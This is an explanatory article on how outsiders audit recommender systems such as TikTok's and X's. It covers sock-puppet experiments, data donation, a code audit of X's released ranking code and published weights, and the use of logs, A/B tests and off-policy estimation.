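# External audits of recommender systems with inside access: what they can find that outside audits cannot

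## Recommender systems and the kinds of audit

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of a platform sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the video that plays next. The platform's operator, the company that builds and runs it, can read the code, look up what a user saw last week and ask the engineers why. Outsiders cannot do these things on their own. In an unauthorized audit, they examine the recommender using only what users or the public can see. An authorized audit is one where the operator gives outsiders inside access, by choice or because a law such as the European Union's Digital Services Act requires it. Most published audits are unauthorized, and one of the best known concerns TikTok.

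TikTok is a short-video app that opens on its "For You" feed. On most social networks, new users start by choosing whom to follow. According to Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), TikTok instead starts with inferences from implicit signals, such as how long the user watches each video. For *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm* (2021), The Wall Street Journal ran more than a hundred bots on this feed and assigned them interests. One bot, posing as a 24-year-old from Kentucky, watched videos with tags like #depression and #sad twice and all other videos once. After 224 videos, or 36 minutes, 93% of what TikTok showed it was about depression. The newspaper called this kind of narrowing a "rabbit hole".

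Aarne (2022), in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, gives those figures and reports an attempt, made with the Finnish magazine Long Play in November 2021, to repeat the experiment with a new bot that followed the same rule. In nearly six hours and roughly 1,100 videos, TikTok showed it two videos about depression, the first at around the 700th video. Two Finnish bots with no interests were shown more, six and four, over the same number of videos. Aarne also ran bots with interests in politics, school, frisbee golf, cooking and cleaning, and their feeds looked much like those of the bots with no interests.

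Around the same time, Der Spiegel reported on internal TikTok documents. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), the documents described a feed that held back some of the content it rated as interesting to a user, because some frustration made the app more addictive.

Aarne thinks the Finnish team found no rabbit holes because TikTok had changed the system in response to the Journal. This is plausible, since the company announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting, but a single run is weak evidence for it. The test conditions might also have weakened the personalization. TikTok had asked for a US phone number, which the team did not have, so the bot browsed logged out. It also used a desktop browser and a connection in Atlanta, and watched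 everything in one long session. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), a later study that also used bots, reports strong amplification of whatever a bot was interested in, typically within the first 200 videos. TikTok may have loosened a restriction by then, or Aarne's bots may never have triggered the personalization. Aarne suspected, among other things, a cap on the number of videos about one topic in a single session. An engineer at TikTok could presumably have looked that up, but the Finnish team could only guess from outside.

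### How a feed gets made

Large recommenders typically work in four steps. The first is to gather candidates. A platform holds too many items to score each one for every user, so it uses several quick methods to make a shortlist. YouTube's engineers, quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), describe retrieving a few hundred videos from an enormous stock. One method picks videos on the same topic as the current one, another picks videos that people often watch along with it, and another uses the user's history.

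Next the system scores the candidates. A model predicts how likely the user is to react to each item in various ways, and numbers called ranking weights set how much each predicted reaction counts. In the simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a share × chance of a share) + …

Facebook once gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. If a post's score depended only on those two weights, a post with a 20% chance of a like and no chance of an emoji reaction would score 0.20. A post with a 5% chance of each would score 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, so it would rank higher even though fewer people would react to it. Critics said this weighting spread misinformation and violent content, and Facebook eventually backtracked.

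The third step is filtering, in which the system removes items that break the platform's rules and demotes items that come close. The order of the steps is not strict. Meßmer and Degeling put moderation at the start, because automated checks run on a video as soon as someone uploads it, and a label from those checks can demote the video at every later stage. In the last step, the system assembles the feed by ordering the remaining items, spacing them out and inserting ads. Aarne noticed that TikTok seemed to avoid ever showing two videos by the same creator in a row. A rule like that would apply at this step, as would a cap on topics.

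A bot records only the final recommendations. If a depressing video is missing from them, it may have dropped out at any of the four steps, for different reasons. A platform also usually has several recommenders. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six YouTube features that make recommendations, each with its own development team and objectives.

The predictions are mostly about engagement. In *Evaluating recommender systems*, a report for the British communications regulator Ofcom, Howard, Neudert and colleagues (2023) define engagement as a set of behaviours in the normal use of a platform that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Likes, comments and watch time are the usual examples, and all three appear in an internal TikTok engineering document that The New York Times obtained in 2021, according to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly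 all-knowing algorithm*. People could be wrong about the correlation, since someone may watch a video to the end and wish afterwards that they hadn't. Aarne worries about this in TikTok's case because lingering for a split second is barely a decision.

Operators run A/B tests to find out what a change to the system does. They assign users to groups at random, give each group a different version and compare the results. Since only chance determined who got which version, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the change. Howard and Neudert's team therefore class such tests as causal, and methods that observe feeds or ask users about them as descriptive. For outside auditors, these tests are mainly a nuisance, because two identical bots running side by side may land in different groups and get different versions of the recommender, and the auditor cannot tell whether this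 has happened.

### Auditing without permission

*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and drawing conclusions from its output about how it works and what effects it may have. Outsiders have four main ways to do this with recommender systems.

The Journal and Aarne used sock puppets, automated accounts that pose as users. The auditor scripts each account's location, interests and habits, and receives a log of every item the platform showed it. Because auditors control the accounts, they can make two that differ in only one habit and attribute any difference between the feeds beyond the usual noise to that habit. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran pairs like this in January and February 2025, with 250 videos per session and four sessions about a day apart.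 They measured the noise with a pair that had identical habits. Of the habits they tested, watching a video had the strongest effect on later recommendations, and the effect grew when the account watched for longer or more than once.

That is about as careful as outside work gets, and it still ran into trouble. The team tried to repeat earlier audits of TikTok, which took roughly nine person-months, partly because the website had changed so much that the old approach no longer worked. They found that a different choice of metric could produce completely different findings. They then used the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to request the data TikTok held on their bots, and learned that in some scenarios the recommender may not have taken likes and follows into account at all. The bots had clicked the buttons, and nothing on the screen showed that the clicks might not count, so the team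 needed a small amount of TikTok's own data to find the problem.

Bots may also behave unlike real users, because their scripts are guesses about how people behave. The Kentucky bot's only programmed interest was depression, which is true of few people. Aarne's bots could pursue only interests that creators name in their tags, which leaves out much of what is on TikTok, such as comedy. Most people use the phone app, but bots usually run in a desktop browser because phone apps are much harder to automate. Using more bots doesn't solve this. Meßmer and Degeling discuss a study that trained 100,000 sock puppets on YouTube, and note that even these might not represent actual users.

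Auditors can establish what is on a platform and how far it has spread by scraping, the automated collection of public pages, or by using a public data interface (API), which the operator provides for downloading data. The auditor enters search terms, hashtags or account names and gets a catalogue of posts with their view counts and comments. When Mozilla Foundation researchers studied TikTok during a German election, TikTok did not yet offer an API, and they complained that this made it nearly impossible to examine its algorithm. An API would have helped only partly, because a catalogue of posts contains nobody's personal feed and so cannot show what the recommender did for any particular user. The operator also decides what data an API provides.

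Auditors can learn more from a catalogue of uploaded videos by comparing it with what sock puppets are shown. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Demokratie im Feed* (2025) compared German parties' share of uploaded videos with their share of the videos that appeared in test profiles' feeds. The Greens had 16.8% of the uploads but 6.3% of the appearances. This gap might come from the ranking weights, a filter or viewers who scroll past Green videos, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

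In data donation, real users download the history that a platform keeps on them, as the GDPR entitles them to do, and give it to researchers, who then know what those users saw. The newspaper Stuttgarter Zeitung, working with a public broadcaster and two research institutions, analysed the feeds of almost 700 German TikTok users. Even at the height of a federal election campaign, explicitly political clips made up less than 4% of the average feed. Researchers cannot measure this share with sock puppets, because the amount of political content in a bot's feed depends on how much its author programmed it to look for.

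But donors are volunteers. The Washington Post's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'* drew on submissions from the newspaper's own readers, who don't represent TikTok's users as a whole. Researchers can try to correct for this, but the correction is partly guesswork because only the operator knows who all the users are. Donated histories also can't reveal causes. If someone's feed is full of depressing videos, the recommender may have pushed them or the person may have looked for them.

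Browser logging is similar to data donation. Volunteers install software, usually a browser extension, that records each item as it appears on their screen. The American news organization The Markup did something similar for Facebook with its Citizen Browser project, which collected the feeds of a panel meant to represent the US public. Unlike donated data, these records do not depend on what the operator chose to include in the download file. However, an extension does not work in a phone app, and it asks more of the volunteers. Clément Henin, who wrote a doctoral thesis on explaining algorithms, told AlgorithmWatch that plug-ins make the selection bias worse, because only people who are keen on auditing will install them. The logs also do not establish what caused the patterns in a feed, unless the researchers use the extension to reorder the feeds at random, which turns the study into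 an experiment.

Despite these serious limits, outside audits have got results quickly and without anyone's consent, in one case at no cost. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, and Twitter's automatic cropping cut out Obama. The post spread widely, and Twitter switched the cropping software off. AlgorithmWatch's *Risky business* lists other advantages of outside audits. Researchers can change their question after collecting the data, which is harder under regulated access, and their work is one of the few independent ways to check whether an operator's own reports are accurate. Such checks are still useful once auditors have inside access, because auditors who work from the operator's data also need a way to tell whether the data are right.

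Outside auditors take a legal risk. According to Meßmer and Degeling, most platforms forbid sock puppets in their terms of service, scraping often breaks the terms too, and users who donate data may lose their accounts. Some operators also sue. X Corp., which runs the former Twitter, brought claims against two nonprofits that had scraped tweets to study hate speech. It lost, and asked the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, to revive the claims. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* describes a hearing at which the judges appeared sceptical. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The appeal was still undecided then. X also lost a different scraping case in May 2024, partly on copyright grounds, according to Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law,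 Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024). These defeats may not reassure a small research group much, since it has to pay its lawyers whether or not it wins.

### What inside access consists of

In an authorized audit, the outsiders get privileged access, meaning they can see things the public cannot. Some would reserve the word "audit" for this kind. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, require formal access to the system and hold that investigations without it can expose flaws but are not audits in the conventional sense. They distinguish between audits in which the auditor tests the system directly and those in which the company does the testing and the auditor checks the evidence. Direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping, but Lam and colleagues base their own procedure on checking evidence because it is more efficient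 and because auditors who run the tests themselves end up judging their own work.

Privileged access comes in four kinds, and the TikTok puzzle gives some idea of how each can be used. One is access to code and settings, which covers the source code, trained models, ranking weights and the configuration live on a given day. With it, an auditor could have checked whether a cap on topics existed in November 2021 and when it took effect.

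Access to data and experiments covers the logs of what users saw and did, the results of A/B tests, and holdout groups, which are randomly chosen users from whom the operator withholds a feature, often for a long time. An auditor could have used the logs to count how many real people had a feed like the Kentucky bot's. That number matters more than anything the bot saw, and no outsider has it. If TikTok tested its changes on a random group before releasing them to everyone, the results would have shown how the changes affected people's use of the app.

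Another kind of access is to records, such as design documents, test reports, and decisions to launch or drop a feature. Der Spiegel's documents were also records, but they were leaked, and Meßmer and Degeling point out that leaked information is hard to verify and may describe a procedure whose current status outsiders don't know. An auditor with the complete records could have found out whether TikTok ever put the idea about frustration into practice, and for how long. The remaining kind of access is to staff, the engineers and managers who can explain what a setting does and which alternatives they tried and abandoned.

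A 2024 scheme for audits of AI systems in general divides access differently. Black-box access lets an auditor query a system and observe its output. White-box access lets an auditor examine its inner workings, such as a model's weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including documentation, data and the findings of internal tests. At the time, auditors of the most advanced AI models mostly had only black-box access. The scheme fits recommenders only loosely. Someone testing a chatbot can put the same question to the same model twice, but a feed depends on everything the account did before and on what other users are doing in the meantime, so, as AlgorithmWatch notes, nobody can run exactly the same experiment on it twice. An outside auditor of a recommender therefore has rather less than black-box access. The logs, test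 results and launch decisions that would have done most to settle the TikTok case nearly all fall under outside-the-box access.

Aarne finished the bot experiments convinced that auditors need this sort of access, more to help fix problems than to find them. The Journal had found something alarming, but its reporters could not say in any detail why the system behaved as it did, or how TikTok might stop it without spoiling the feed for people with harmless niche interests. Aarne suspects that TikTok's response did spoil the feed for some of them, and doubts that it helped the users at risk, who could still follow accounts that post depressing videos and browse those. To judge whether a fix leaves people better off overall, an auditor has to know what else the operator could have done and how each option would have affected a broad range of users. Jonathan Stray, a researcher on recommender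 systems at Berkeley, told AlgorithmWatch in 2022 that audits in collaboration with the operator would be the most reliable method. He added that even with full access, "it's not yet clear exactly how an audit would work".

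## Access to code, models and live settings

Hardly anyone has audited a recommender system by reading its code. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, cited by Bekavac and Mayer (2026), found only one that had inspected source code, a study of news apps. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, published a code audit of X (formerly Twitter). Their audit shows fairly precisely what the limits of partial access are. X gave them nothing beyond the code it had already put online, so they could read files that operators normally keep private, but they had no engineers to ask and no access to trained models or live settings.

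Twitter first published its recommender code in March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk promised that anyone interested could now determine, "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Messing wrote in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that the files looked authentic but lacked key parameters, the trained models and the data. X updated the code in July 2023 and again in September 2025, when a single change added 65,319 lines and brought Grok, the company's language model, into the recommender. Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 version.

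### Tracing the feed backwards

The release holds about 615,000 lines of code, mostly in Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services. That is too much to read from beginning to end, so Bekavac and Mayer listed the components that X publicly describes as live or new, opened the code that assembles the finished feed, and traced each decision back to whatever produces it. Each trace ended either in code they could read or at what they call a dead-end, where running code depends on something that X did not release. They also checked whether the pipeline that serves the feed ever calls each component.

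They used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references across files, and verified every claim about the code themselves. The size of a codebase is probably less of an obstacle than it used to be, but the choice of model matters. When X released more code in August 2026, the most widely shared summary came from Grok Bot, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's blog post *Excluded to reduce gameability*. Anyone who read only that summary was relying on the operator's own AI to describe the operator's code.

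Bekavac and Mayer put each component into one of four classes. A component is "fully inspectable" if both its logic and its numbers are in the release, like the rule that drops posts older than 48 hours. It is "parameter-dependent" if the logic is public but X can set the numbers elsewhere. It is "interface only" if the code calls an outside service, such as Grok to label posts, so an auditor can see what comes back but not how the service produced it. "Opaque" components appear in the release only by name. One is an internal table of "evergreen" posts, which can reach people's feeds by extra routes, and nothing in the release shows how a post gets into the table.

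### One reply, step by step

Bekavac and Mayer show how the classes work by following one post through the 2025 code. The post is a reply by a user who pays for X Premium and so has a blue checkmark. X is building the "For You" feed of a person who does not follow this user.

The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. To be included, the reply must appear in one of roughly 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Settings determine which of these sources run and how many posts each supplies, so an auditor cannot estimate the reply's chances of inclusion. Hard-coded rules then require that the reply be less than 48 hours old, not be a duplicate, and not have been seen by the viewer already.

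The system then attaches information to the reply: the author's checkmark, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. All of this comes from services outside the release. So does the ranking model, called Navi, which uses the information to predict 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like the reply. The weighted sum of these predictions is the base score. The code multiplies it by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply:

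0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625

A reply with a base score of 0.08 would therefore end up at 0.045, behind an original post from a followed account that scored 0.05. Then, if X has switched them on, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. If the reply isn't removed, it appears in the feed among advertisements and other inserted modules.

Each 0.75 is a default, the value the code uses when nobody has set another, so the release does not establish that X cuts strangers' replies by 44%. X can override the default while the system is running, and can give different experiment groups different values. The 30 ranking weights that the release names for the base score all default to zero. With those defaults, every post on X would have a base score of zero, and the discount would have no effect. X obviously does not run the system like that. It keeps the real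 values in a configuration outside the release.

The code does include the range that each weight may take, but this helps very little. The weight on a predicted report of a post can be anywhere from −20,000 to 0, so a predicted report can never help a post. For 22 of the other weights, the range is −10,000 to 10,000, so auditors can't tell from it whether the reaction counts for or against a post. The code also has an option, off by default, to add random noise to the weights, different for each user and day. If X turned it on, identical sock puppets could get different rankings even within the same experiment group.

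### What the missing parts would settle

The audit found 13 dead ends in the code that serves the feed. For each one, Bekavac and Mayer state the question that access would answer. The table groups the dead ends.

| Missing from the 2025 release | Class | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Navi, the default ranking model | Interface only | How does the system score posts, and how much do the checkmark and Grok's labels count? |
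| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model | Interface only | Does it rank posts, and how? |
| Live values of the 30 ranking weights | Parameter-dependent | Which reactions does the system reward? |
| Grok's prompts and model, its label definitions and its topic codes | Interface only; the definitions are opaque | How does a post earn a label? |
| On/off switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen posts and logging | Parameter-dependent | Which components run at all? |
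| Evergreen table and evergreen video index | Opaque; interface only | Who or what selects this content? |
| Source of the checkmarks that are not blue | Opaque | How does X assign them? |
| Product behind the video carousel | Opaque | Which rules apply to videos? |
| Interest-similarity scores and the settings and data for reputation scores | Interface only; parameter-dependent | How do similarity and reputation enter the ranking? |

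Navi matters most to anyone who wants to know whether paying X increases a post's reach. In March 2023, paying did raise a post's score, because the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer has those multipliers. The checkmark is now one of many inputs to Navi, and it may raise a post's score, lower it or barely change it. An auditor with access to Navi could score pairs of posts that are identical except for the checkmark and compare the results. This would still not measure reach. As the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out about the 2023 multipliers, a post with twice the score does not get twice the audience, and finding out how much more it gets takes an A/B test.

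The ranking weights would show what X is trying to get people to do. Phoenix, for example, predicts whether a viewer will take a screenshot of a post. The code lists screenshots among the positive reactions, but without the weights an auditor cannot tell whether a likely screenshot moves a post up by a lot or not at all.

It is unclear how often Grok labels an ordinary post "spam", which removes it from strangers' feeds. The filter itself is a few readable lines, but the release does not define spam, "slop" or low quality, and a label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. For example, Bekavac and Mayer report that the "safety blocklist" of Meta's AI agent Muse included the websites of The New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

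One Grok label sorts posts into political categories, including left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for metrics and it does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. They also found that, if a logging switch is on, the system records the viewer's user ID and how many posts of each leaning it served. It cannot be determined from the code whether another service uses those counts, perhaps for advertising.

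The switches may be the easiest item to disclose, and an audit's findings can depend on them. Grok's labels are off by default. If the live system used that default, the labels would play no part in filtering or ranking, and much of what the audit found about them would not apply to the live system. X's announcements make this unlikely, but they are the only evidence, because the live value of the switch is undisclosed.

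### Code that no longer runs

An auditor can also go wrong by assuming that all the code in a release is in use. Each update to X's release left older code in place. The 2025 update rebuilt the For You feed around a single pipeline, but three pipelines from 2023 are still in the files. They read 36 settings that the current release does not define, including 17 old ranking weights and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts.

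Another of the 36 dead ends in the code exempted authors with checkmarks from a rule that a post normally needed a like or a follow from somebody in the viewer's network to reach strangers. The exemption was on by default in July 2023. Someone searching the 2025 code for special treatment of paying users would find it within minutes and could publish it as news, although nothing in the 2025 feed calls it. Bekavac and Mayer admit that their own procedure would have produced findings like this if they had not checked which code the feed can reach.

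An auditor also can't tell from a file's age whether its code is live. The release still includes a recommendation service from 2023 that places posts by authors with blue checkmarks ahead of all others, and X's published code for push notifications calls it. So an auditor has to trace every case separately, unless the operator marks which code is live. Bekavac and Mayer ask for a list of live code, which seems a modest request, since any engineer on the team could presumably draw one up for their own part of the system.

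### Language models in the ranking pipeline

The 2023 code included software for detecting abusive posts. X published the code for training the classifier and the eight kinds of abuse it looked for, but withheld the trained model. A researcher who later obtained that model could have worked out which posts it classed as abusive. By 2025, labels from Grok had partly replaced this software. Grok labels each post using a prompt that outsiders have not seen, and the released code only receives the label.

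Publishing Grok's prompts and trained model would help, but Bekavac and Mayer argue that it would not make the labels reproducible, because a language model can label the same post differently on a second run. This may be slightly too strong, since an operator can switch off most of the randomness in a language model, and an auditor with the exact version and prompt could then get close to the original label. In X's case, checking stored labels would be easier. Grok labels each post once and the system stores the result, so an auditor with access to the stored labels could compare a sample with human judgments and count the mistakes without running Grok.

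In January 2026, X published a separate, rewritten recommender whose ranking model is a new version of Phoenix built on Grok's architecture. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it. According to its documentation (X, 2026), the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The model learns what to predict only from what a user has liked, replied to and shared.

If posts by some group do badly in a system like this, the cause may be a pattern that the model learned from millions of users' clicks rather than any line of code. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* quotes the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann, who thinks that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a right-wing slant into the code, because a model trained on engagement learns by itself that anger keeps people on the platform. That could be true, but it is a claim about what the model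 learned, so an auditor would have to test it on the trained model, with realistic user histories as input.

### The live weights X published in August 2026

The rewritten code was at first less informative than the old code. In 2023, Twitter had published ranking weights in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. The January 2026 release left the weights out "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. An update in May added a miniature version of Phoenix that anyone could run. But the code around the model would not compile when the developer Björn Roberg tried it, according to Roberg's *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*. More than sixty settings had names but no values, and one file had a dangling "and" where somebody had deleted half of a condition.

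On 13 August 2026, X published the values, which Antipov (2026) lists in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A predicted like counts 0.5, a repost 1, and a reply or a quotation 5. Copying a post's link to send it elsewhere counts 20, forty times as much as a like. Marking a post "not interested" counts −43.2, blocking the author −31.2, muting the author −58.8 and reporting the post −234. The discount for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow is 0.75, the same as the default in the old code, so guessing this value from the default would have been correct.

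The weights apply to predictions for one viewer, not to counts of what other people have done. X had to add an explanation to the code the next day because people had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Suppose the viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post, which adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to its score. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes. At exactly a thousandth, the chance of a report is 0.005%, which subtracts 234 × 0.00005 = 0.0117, a bit less than half of what the like added. To know how much a reaction matters in practice, an auditor needs the typical predictions as well as the weights, and the predictions are not in the code.

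Still, this release lets outsiders check some things they used to guess at. Aarne could only infer from bots that TikTok seemed to space out videos by the same creator. X's code shows that each further post by the same author has its score halved again, down to a floor of a quarter. The code also explains a common complaint, that an author's regular readers react as usual while new readers stop arriving. This can happen because posts with certain labels stay visible to the author's followers but are no longer recommended to strangers. X is testing a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels on their own accounts and posts.

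The numbers go out of date quickly, and an auditor who watches one weight in isolation could easily get the direction of a change wrong. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by the marketer Mick, is not a rigorous source, but it goes through the releases one by one. It lists the weight on "not interested" at −55.72 in early December, after four changes in under four months. That was a larger penalty than before, but the weight on a like had also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the number of likes needed to offset the penalty fell from 86 to 79. The weight on a copied link stayed at 20, so the number of copied links needed rose from 2.2 to 2.8.

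Mick also reports that For You now takes only original posts, not replies, from accounts the viewer does not follow. If so, the reply that the 2025 code cut to 0.5625 of its score would no longer be eligible. The earlier problem with switches remains. X has described a new rule that gives posts that fish for replies no credit for the replies they attract, but the public code lacks the last switch that would put the rule into effect.

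### What complete code would still leave out

Suppose an operator handed over everything, with every live setting and no dead code. The auditor would still lack the data, and the code does little without it. X's reputation score for accounts is a good example, because the formula is fully inspectable:

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank), rounded and kept between 0 and 100

PageRank measures an account's standing in a network, and it rises when accounts with high standing follow that account. Anyone can check the formula, but nobody outside X can calculate an account's score, because that requires a snapshot of who follows whom across the whole platform. Similarly, an auditor can read how X's software sorts some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities of interest without learning what any of the communities is about. An auditor can learn even less about a trained ranking model from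 its code, because the same code trained on other people's clicks would produce a different feed. The version of the new Phoenix that outsiders can train and run comes with synthetic data, so it does not reflect how real people on X behave.

Auditors cannot reliably make up for missing parts of a system by rebuilding them. Bekavac and Mayer cite research by Hidasi and Czapp, who found that even published recommendation methods give materially different results depending on whose implementation is used.

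Complexity also limits what access to the system can reveal, even to the operator. When dozens of services feed into one ranking and separate teams maintain them, probably few engineers understand the whole system. MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that in July 2026 X fixed a fault in its recommender that may have been pushing too much content from accounts people do not follow into the main feed. If the people who wrote the system can miss such a fault despite full access to the code and live settings, an outsider with a few weeks to read it will miss more.

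An auditor also cannot tell from the code how often a rule takes effect. A filter's code can look the same whether it removes one post in ten or one in ten million, so the auditor has to watch the system run or check the logs. Nor does reading the public code show whether it is the code that runs. Musk promised in July 2026 to let third parties check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

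### Inspections behind closed doors

Anyone can read the code that X has released, but authorized inspections are usually limited to a few selected inspectors. The best-known case is TikTok's arrangement with Oracle, the American software company that stores its US data. TikTok wanted to reassure American politicians that its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, was not manipulating the feed. In August 2022, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2022), Oracle began "regular vetting and validation" of the models that recommend and moderate videos. TikTok states in a timeline that a centre for inspecting source code opened in Maryland in January 2023. That May, BNN Bloomberg reported that Oracle had inspected portions of the code and would soon get full access.

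On paper, this is far better access than Bekavac and Mayer had, yet Oracle does not appear to have published any findings. In May 2024, Lawfare noted that TikTok had said little about its progress since first presenting the plan. Under the 2026 deal that split off TikTok's US business, Oracle agreed to monitor the new company's security and help review ByteDance's source code. Four months later, Senator Markey complained in a letter to Oracle about how little information had come out. He also doubted that reading source code could reliably expose manipulation, for instance if someone hid malicious code in an urgent security patch. He asked Oracle to disclose, among other things, the contractual terms of its role in the review.

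Oracle was looking for tampering and security holes. Finding none would not have shown whether the feed was good for its users, which was the subject of the Journal's depression experiment. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X let some researchers see the August 2026 code before everyone else, but without naming them.

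## Access to logs and experiments inside the platform

Even after reading all of a recommender's code, an auditor needs the system's logs and the operator's experiments to find out how each rule affects people.

### What the logs hold

Donated data cover only what the platform showed the donors. The platform's logs of the same visits can also contain the candidate items that never reached the feed, the score each one got, the step at which it was removed, and the experiment groups the user was in. The platform's full logs cover every user, including those who would never volunteer for a study.

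Logs like these could settle some questions that outside audits leave open, such as why the German Greens appeared in Bertelsmann Stiftung's test feeds much less often than their share of TikTok uploads would suggest. An auditor could calculate the Greens' share at each step. If it held steady among the candidates and fell after ranking, the cause would lie in the predictions or the weights. If it fell after filtering, the auditor would look at the moderation rules.

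An operator may keep only a sample of this data, because storing every score would be expensive. X's 2025 code, for example, gathered about 1,700 candidates per feed. The auditor also has to know what each field in the log means and when its meaning changed. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which governs data access for approved researchers under the Digital Services Act, operators should supply codebooks and changelogs with the data. Its examples of what researchers can request include individual users' histories of what they saw and did, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests.

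Old logs are useful for studying deleted content. Platforms delete terrorist videos as soon as they identify them, so it is hard to use live tests to study how people come across these videos. Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, point out that logs from before a deletion still show who watched the video.

### Two outcomes for every user

Like donated histories, logs alone rarely show what a recommender caused. For example, an auditor who finds that heavy users are more often depressed still has to work out whether recommenders make people depressed or depressed people use recommenders more (CITRIS Policy Lab, *Guidance to EU on DSA*, 2023).

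Statisticians describe the problem by giving every user two potential outcomes. Y(1) is 1 if a user would see a self-harm video this week under a new ranking rule, and 0 if not. Y(0) is defined the same way for the old rule. The effect of the new rule on this user is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because the user gets only one of the two feeds.

An A/B test gets round this by estimating the average effect instead. Because chance assigns the users, each group stands in for what would have happened to everybody under its rule, so:

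estimated average effect = mean outcome under the new rule − mean outcome under the old rule

If 2.1% of the first group and 2.0% of the second saw a self-harm video, the estimated effect is 0.1 percentage points. A holdout group works the same way and also reveals effects that build slowly, if the operator keeps it long enough. Both designs assume that one user's group doesn't affect another user's outcome, which is doubtful on a social network.

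### How many users a test needs

Chance alone will produce some difference between any two groups. A common rule of thumb gives the number of users that each group needs:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the share of users with the outcome under the old rule, and δ is the smallest change the experimenter wants to detect. The 16 comes from the conventions of accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ. To meet both, δ has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, which is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives a coefficient of 2 × 2.8² ≈ 16.

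To detect a rise in exposure from 2% to 2.1% of users, a test needs 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.001² = 313,600 users per group. On a platform with 100 million users, that rise means another 100,000 people see the content. With 1,000 users per group, the smallest detectable change is √(0.3136/1,000), or about 1.8 percentage points, so exposure would have to nearly double for the test to detect it reliably.

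Outside researchers seldom get more than about a thousand participants. Allen and Tucker's *Platform-independent experiments on social media* discusses a browser extension that reordered the real feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days, using a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. An experiment with that many people, split into two equal groups, could detect a change of about 2.2 percentage points from a base rate of 2%. Small experiments are still worth running because outcomes that vary for everyone, such as answers on a scale, can need far fewer participants than rare events do.

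### Estimating the effect of an untried rule

An A/B test covers only the versions that somebody has built and shown to users. If the operator has logged the probability with which the system chose each item, an auditor can sometimes estimate what a different rule would have done. The method is inverse propensity weighting, also known as inverse propensity scoring, which *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) traces back to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. It gives more weight to the records that the new rule would have made more common:

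estimate = (1/n) × Σ [new probability of the item shown / old probability of the item shown] × outcome

The sum runs over all n records, and both probabilities are for the particular user in that record.

Suppose that two posts compete for the top of the feed. The old rule picks post A with probability 0.8 and post B with probability 0.2. Over 1,000 visits, A appears 800 times and users hide it 80 times, while B appears 200 times and users hide it 10 times. So users hide the top post in 9% of visits. The auditor wants to know what would happen if A had a probability of 0.3 and B of 0.7. Each record of A gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each record of B gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5:

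(80 × 0.375 + 10 × 3.5) / 1,000 = 0.065

Users would hide the top post in about 6.5% of visits, and the auditor can learn this without showing anyone the new feed. In this example, the two posts' separate hide rates would have given the same answer. The auditor needs the weights when the probabilities differ from user to user, for instance because the old rule showed B mainly to people who were likely to enjoy it.

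The method can evaluate a new rule only on items that the old rule showed often enough, a requirement that *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) calls "common support". A recommender that always puts the highest-scoring item first has no randomness. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) says that all existing estimators "fail drastically" on logs from such systems, and proposes a new one for this case.

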